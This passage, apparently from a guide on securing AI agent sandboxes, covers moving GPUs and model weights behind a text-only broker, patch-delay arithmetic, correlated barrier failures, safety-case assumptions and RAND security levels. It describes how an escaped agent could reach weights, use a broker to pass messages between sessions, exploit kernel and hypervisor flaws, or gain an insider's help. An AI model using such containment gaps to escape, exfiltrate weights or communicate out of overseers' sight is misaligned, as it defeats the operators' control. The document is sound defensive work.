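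An escape from setup C would also give the agent the weights, because the model runs on the same server. In setups A and B, an escaped agent would still have to find the server where the model runs. An operator shouldn't use setup C for the assumed agent, however quickly they patch it.

### Moving the GPU out of the code sandbox

The operator can fix most of this by splitting the server in two. One machine keeps the GPU, the weights and the serving software, and runs no programs that the agent wrote. The agent's code runs on a CPU-only machine built like setup A or B. Between them is a small program, here called a broker, preferably on a machine of its own:

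1. The model produces text asking to run a command.
2. The broker checks the request's format and length and passes it to the sandbox.
3. The sandbox runs the command.
4. The broker collects a limited amount of output and adds it, as text, to the model's next input.

The split removes the Container Toolkit, the driver, and the GPU's firmware and memory from the code sandbox's list of trusted layers, and adds the broker. The GPU still processes numbers derived from the agent's text, but the operator chose the programs that process them. It's hard to see how an agent could carry out a Rowhammer attack through text alone, though nobody has proved it impossible.

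The split only helps if the broker does its job, and it has several:

- It must survive any data the sandbox sends. Plain text is much safer than images, archives or file formats that can carry code.
- It must never run the output or pass it to a command line on the model's side.
- It should offer one operation. If the sandbox can also ask the model server to load a file or change a setting, it has an administrator's tool.
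- It has to return each result to the session that requested it, or agents could use it to exchange messages.
- It should limit how much data passes, keep a log the agent can't change, and stop everything if a check fails.

A broker like this could be short enough to audit thoroughly or even prove correct, which is infeasible for a GPU driver.

Limits on volume are particularly useful for protecting weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) observes that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to its full weights, and that frontier models' weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to leave. The same limit wouldn't stop a password from leaving, and it would do little to protect research secrets, since RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns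 that a brief conversation can reveal some of them.

The broker also can't detect whether a command is harmful. The model and the code it wrote are parts of the same agent, and the broker is there to let them communicate. The sandbox therefore needs its own egress rules. An agent that has to run its own GPU programs can't do so in this setup and needs a dedicated machine with passthrough.

### Known flaws and the risks of patching

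Even a short list of layers needs regular patches. As an illustration, suppose that researchers disclose twelve relevant flaws a year, that the operator takes five days to patch each one, and that these periods never overlap:

12 × 5 = 60 days, and 60 / 365 ≈ 16%.

The sandbox then has a known, unpatched flaw on about one day in six. Patching within a day would cut that to 12 days a year, or about 3%. But Ubuntu still listed the Unix-socket flaw as unfixed 48 days after Linux's developers had published their fix. If a vendor took that long to ship one of the twelve patches, the total would rise to 103 days, or 28%.

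These figures count only the days after a flaw becomes public. Zapscape had been in KVM for about six years by then, and an agent able to find it could have used it at any time in those years. Fast patching doesn't help before a flaw becomes public, so the operator also needs barriers that don't depend on the patched software.

However, waiting to install a public fix is becoming more dangerous. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a Google report that attackers are using language models to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they fix. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* advised administrators to speed up patching for Januscape, even though the university knew of no attacks, and to check their own vendor's tracker because the upstream version number alone might mislead them.

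Patches can cause outages, as several organisations found in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and the company traced the problem partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun deploying over the summer. Six days later, a classified network at the US National Security Agency went down. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed security patches, saying that some systems did not "come back up" afterwards. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

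These outages suggest that rehearsing recovery is more useful than a long test period, though there are too few of them to show how often patches fail. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for months, so another week of testing probably wouldn't have revealed it.

For a fleet of sandboxes, patching quickly matters more than testing at length. The operator can update a tenth of the hosts, run ordinary jobs on them for a few hours, confirm that forbidden connections still fail, and then update the rest. If a patch for a serious escape breaks the hosts, the operator should stop the agents until the patch works, because going back to the old kernel would reopen the hole. Firewall updates need more caution because a bad one could let all traffic through, so the firewall should be set to block all traffic when it fails.

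The trade-off differs between the setups. AWS patches the hosts in setup A, so the customer can't speed up or delay the patches. In setup C, operators will be tempted to put off driver updates until running GPU jobs finish.

### Two barriers with one flaw in common

Operators often add a second barrier in case the first fails. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that an agent must break two barriers and that each fails with probability 5%. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability

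0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Now add a 2% chance of a shared flaw that breaks both at once. In the other 98% of cases, the barriers fail independently as before:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 0.02245, or about 2.2%.

The risk is nine times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared flaw. Improving each barrier until it failed only 1% of the time would reduce the total to about 2.0%. The operator would reduce the risk far more by removing whatever the barriers have in common.

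In setup B, the microVM and the host's firewall both depend on the host kernel, which contained the PwnEscape flaw, so the two barriers are less separate than they look. Moving the firewall to a network card that the host can't control would make them much more independent. Setup A is better in this respect because AWS's networking runs on separate cards, although one company builds and administers both the cards and the hosts. In any setup, a shared administrator password can undo the separation.

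Barriers with no common code can still fail together because they face the same agent. A model skilled enough to break a hypervisor is more likely than the average model to find a flaw in a firewall. Nobody has measured the 5% or the 2% for any real sandbox, so this arithmetic can't produce a risk figure for a board, though it is useful for deciding which dependency to remove first.

### Stating untested assumptions in a safety case

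A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For setup B, the main claim might be that agents based on a named model and running on a named host configuration can't reach another customer's data before a certain date. That claim depends on narrower claims about each layer, which eventually depend on assumptions that nobody has tested.

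Each assumption needs its own entry, specific enough that it could be proved false. The entries below are more useful than "The hypervisor is secure," which is too vague.

| Assumption | Evidence so far | What would show it to be false | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host kernel safely handles any packet from a guest | Fuzzing; PwnEscape showed it to be false for older kernels | Another flaw in the network code | No credentials or customer data on the host |
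| Sandboxes can't reach the management network | A connection attempt after every change | A successful connection | Separate administrator accounts |
| The GPU's firmware withstands any command from a guest | Untested by outsiders | A vendor bulletin or independent research | One agent per physical server |
| No employee helps the agent | Untested; access logs only | An unexplained change to the firewall | Two people must approve each change |

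The operator can test the second assumption in minutes and has no excuse not to. Outsiders can do far less about the third. A safety case should distinguish between these situations and state who accepted each remaining risk and when it will be reviewed.

Vendors' documents often give only part of what the entry needs. Saidi names only two of the Nitro proof's assumptions, so a safety case for setup A should take the full list from AWS's whitepaper and add the parts of the engine that the proof doesn't yet cover. The safety case's conclusion should then be that the agent can't read another VM's memory *if* these assumptions hold. Readers who doubt an assumption can see which other claims depend on it.

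### What RAND's security levels ask

AI developers often describe their security using the five levels in RAND's 2024 report on the theft of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts and matched each level to a more capable class of attacker. *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, summarises three of them. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn level 5 into requirements for protecting data centres against attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

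At level 3, RAND already expects copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, which let people use a model without being able to copy it. The broker arrangement fits this expectation much better than Setup C, which fits it poorly because code that escapes its container can read the weights from the same machine.

At Level 5, the evidence in all three tables is weaker. An attacker years ahead of public research may know of flaws in closed firmware that no bulletin mentions, and may be able to flip bits in HBM, so "no known flaw" and prompt patching count for very little. A proof still counts, but only for the code it covers.

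These levels aren't ratings of containment. RAND's 2024 report leaves out attacks on a model's integrity and the misuse of legitimate interfaces, so a developer could protect its weights very well and still let an agent misuse a package proxy. The levels also come from the judgement of experts, who disagreed among themselves, rather than from measured break-in rates. In its 2026 report on research secrets, RAND calls its adapted framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". An operator who claims a level should say which attacker and which asset it refers to, and should assess the sandbox separately.

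### Signs that an assessment has gone wrong

Citing a proof for a configuration it doesn't cover is probably the easiest mistake to catch. For example, seL4's proofs don't apply to a typical multicore x86 server running VMs, and the Nitro proof doesn't extend to a VM with its own GPU. Anyone who cites a proof should be able to show that the server matches the configuration the proof covers.

Other warning signs take a little more reading:

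- The evidence concerns a different question, such as an audit of staff access or an attestation report offered as proof that a guest can't escape.
- The assessor counts a container inside a microVM as a second barrier, after assuming that the agent has root in the guest.
- "No known flaws" appears beside closed firmware, with no record of who has looked for any.
- The list of trusted layers stops at the edge of the VM and leaves out the package proxy, name lookup and the connection to the model.
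- The assessment treats a patched version number as proof that the patch works, which would have been a mistake with NVIDIA's Container Toolkit in 2024.
- Nobody can name a result that would have led the assessor to reject the setup.

An assessment of setup B from before October 2026 relied on host networking code that contained PwnEscape. If its conclusions haven't changed since then, the assessment is probably no longer maintained.
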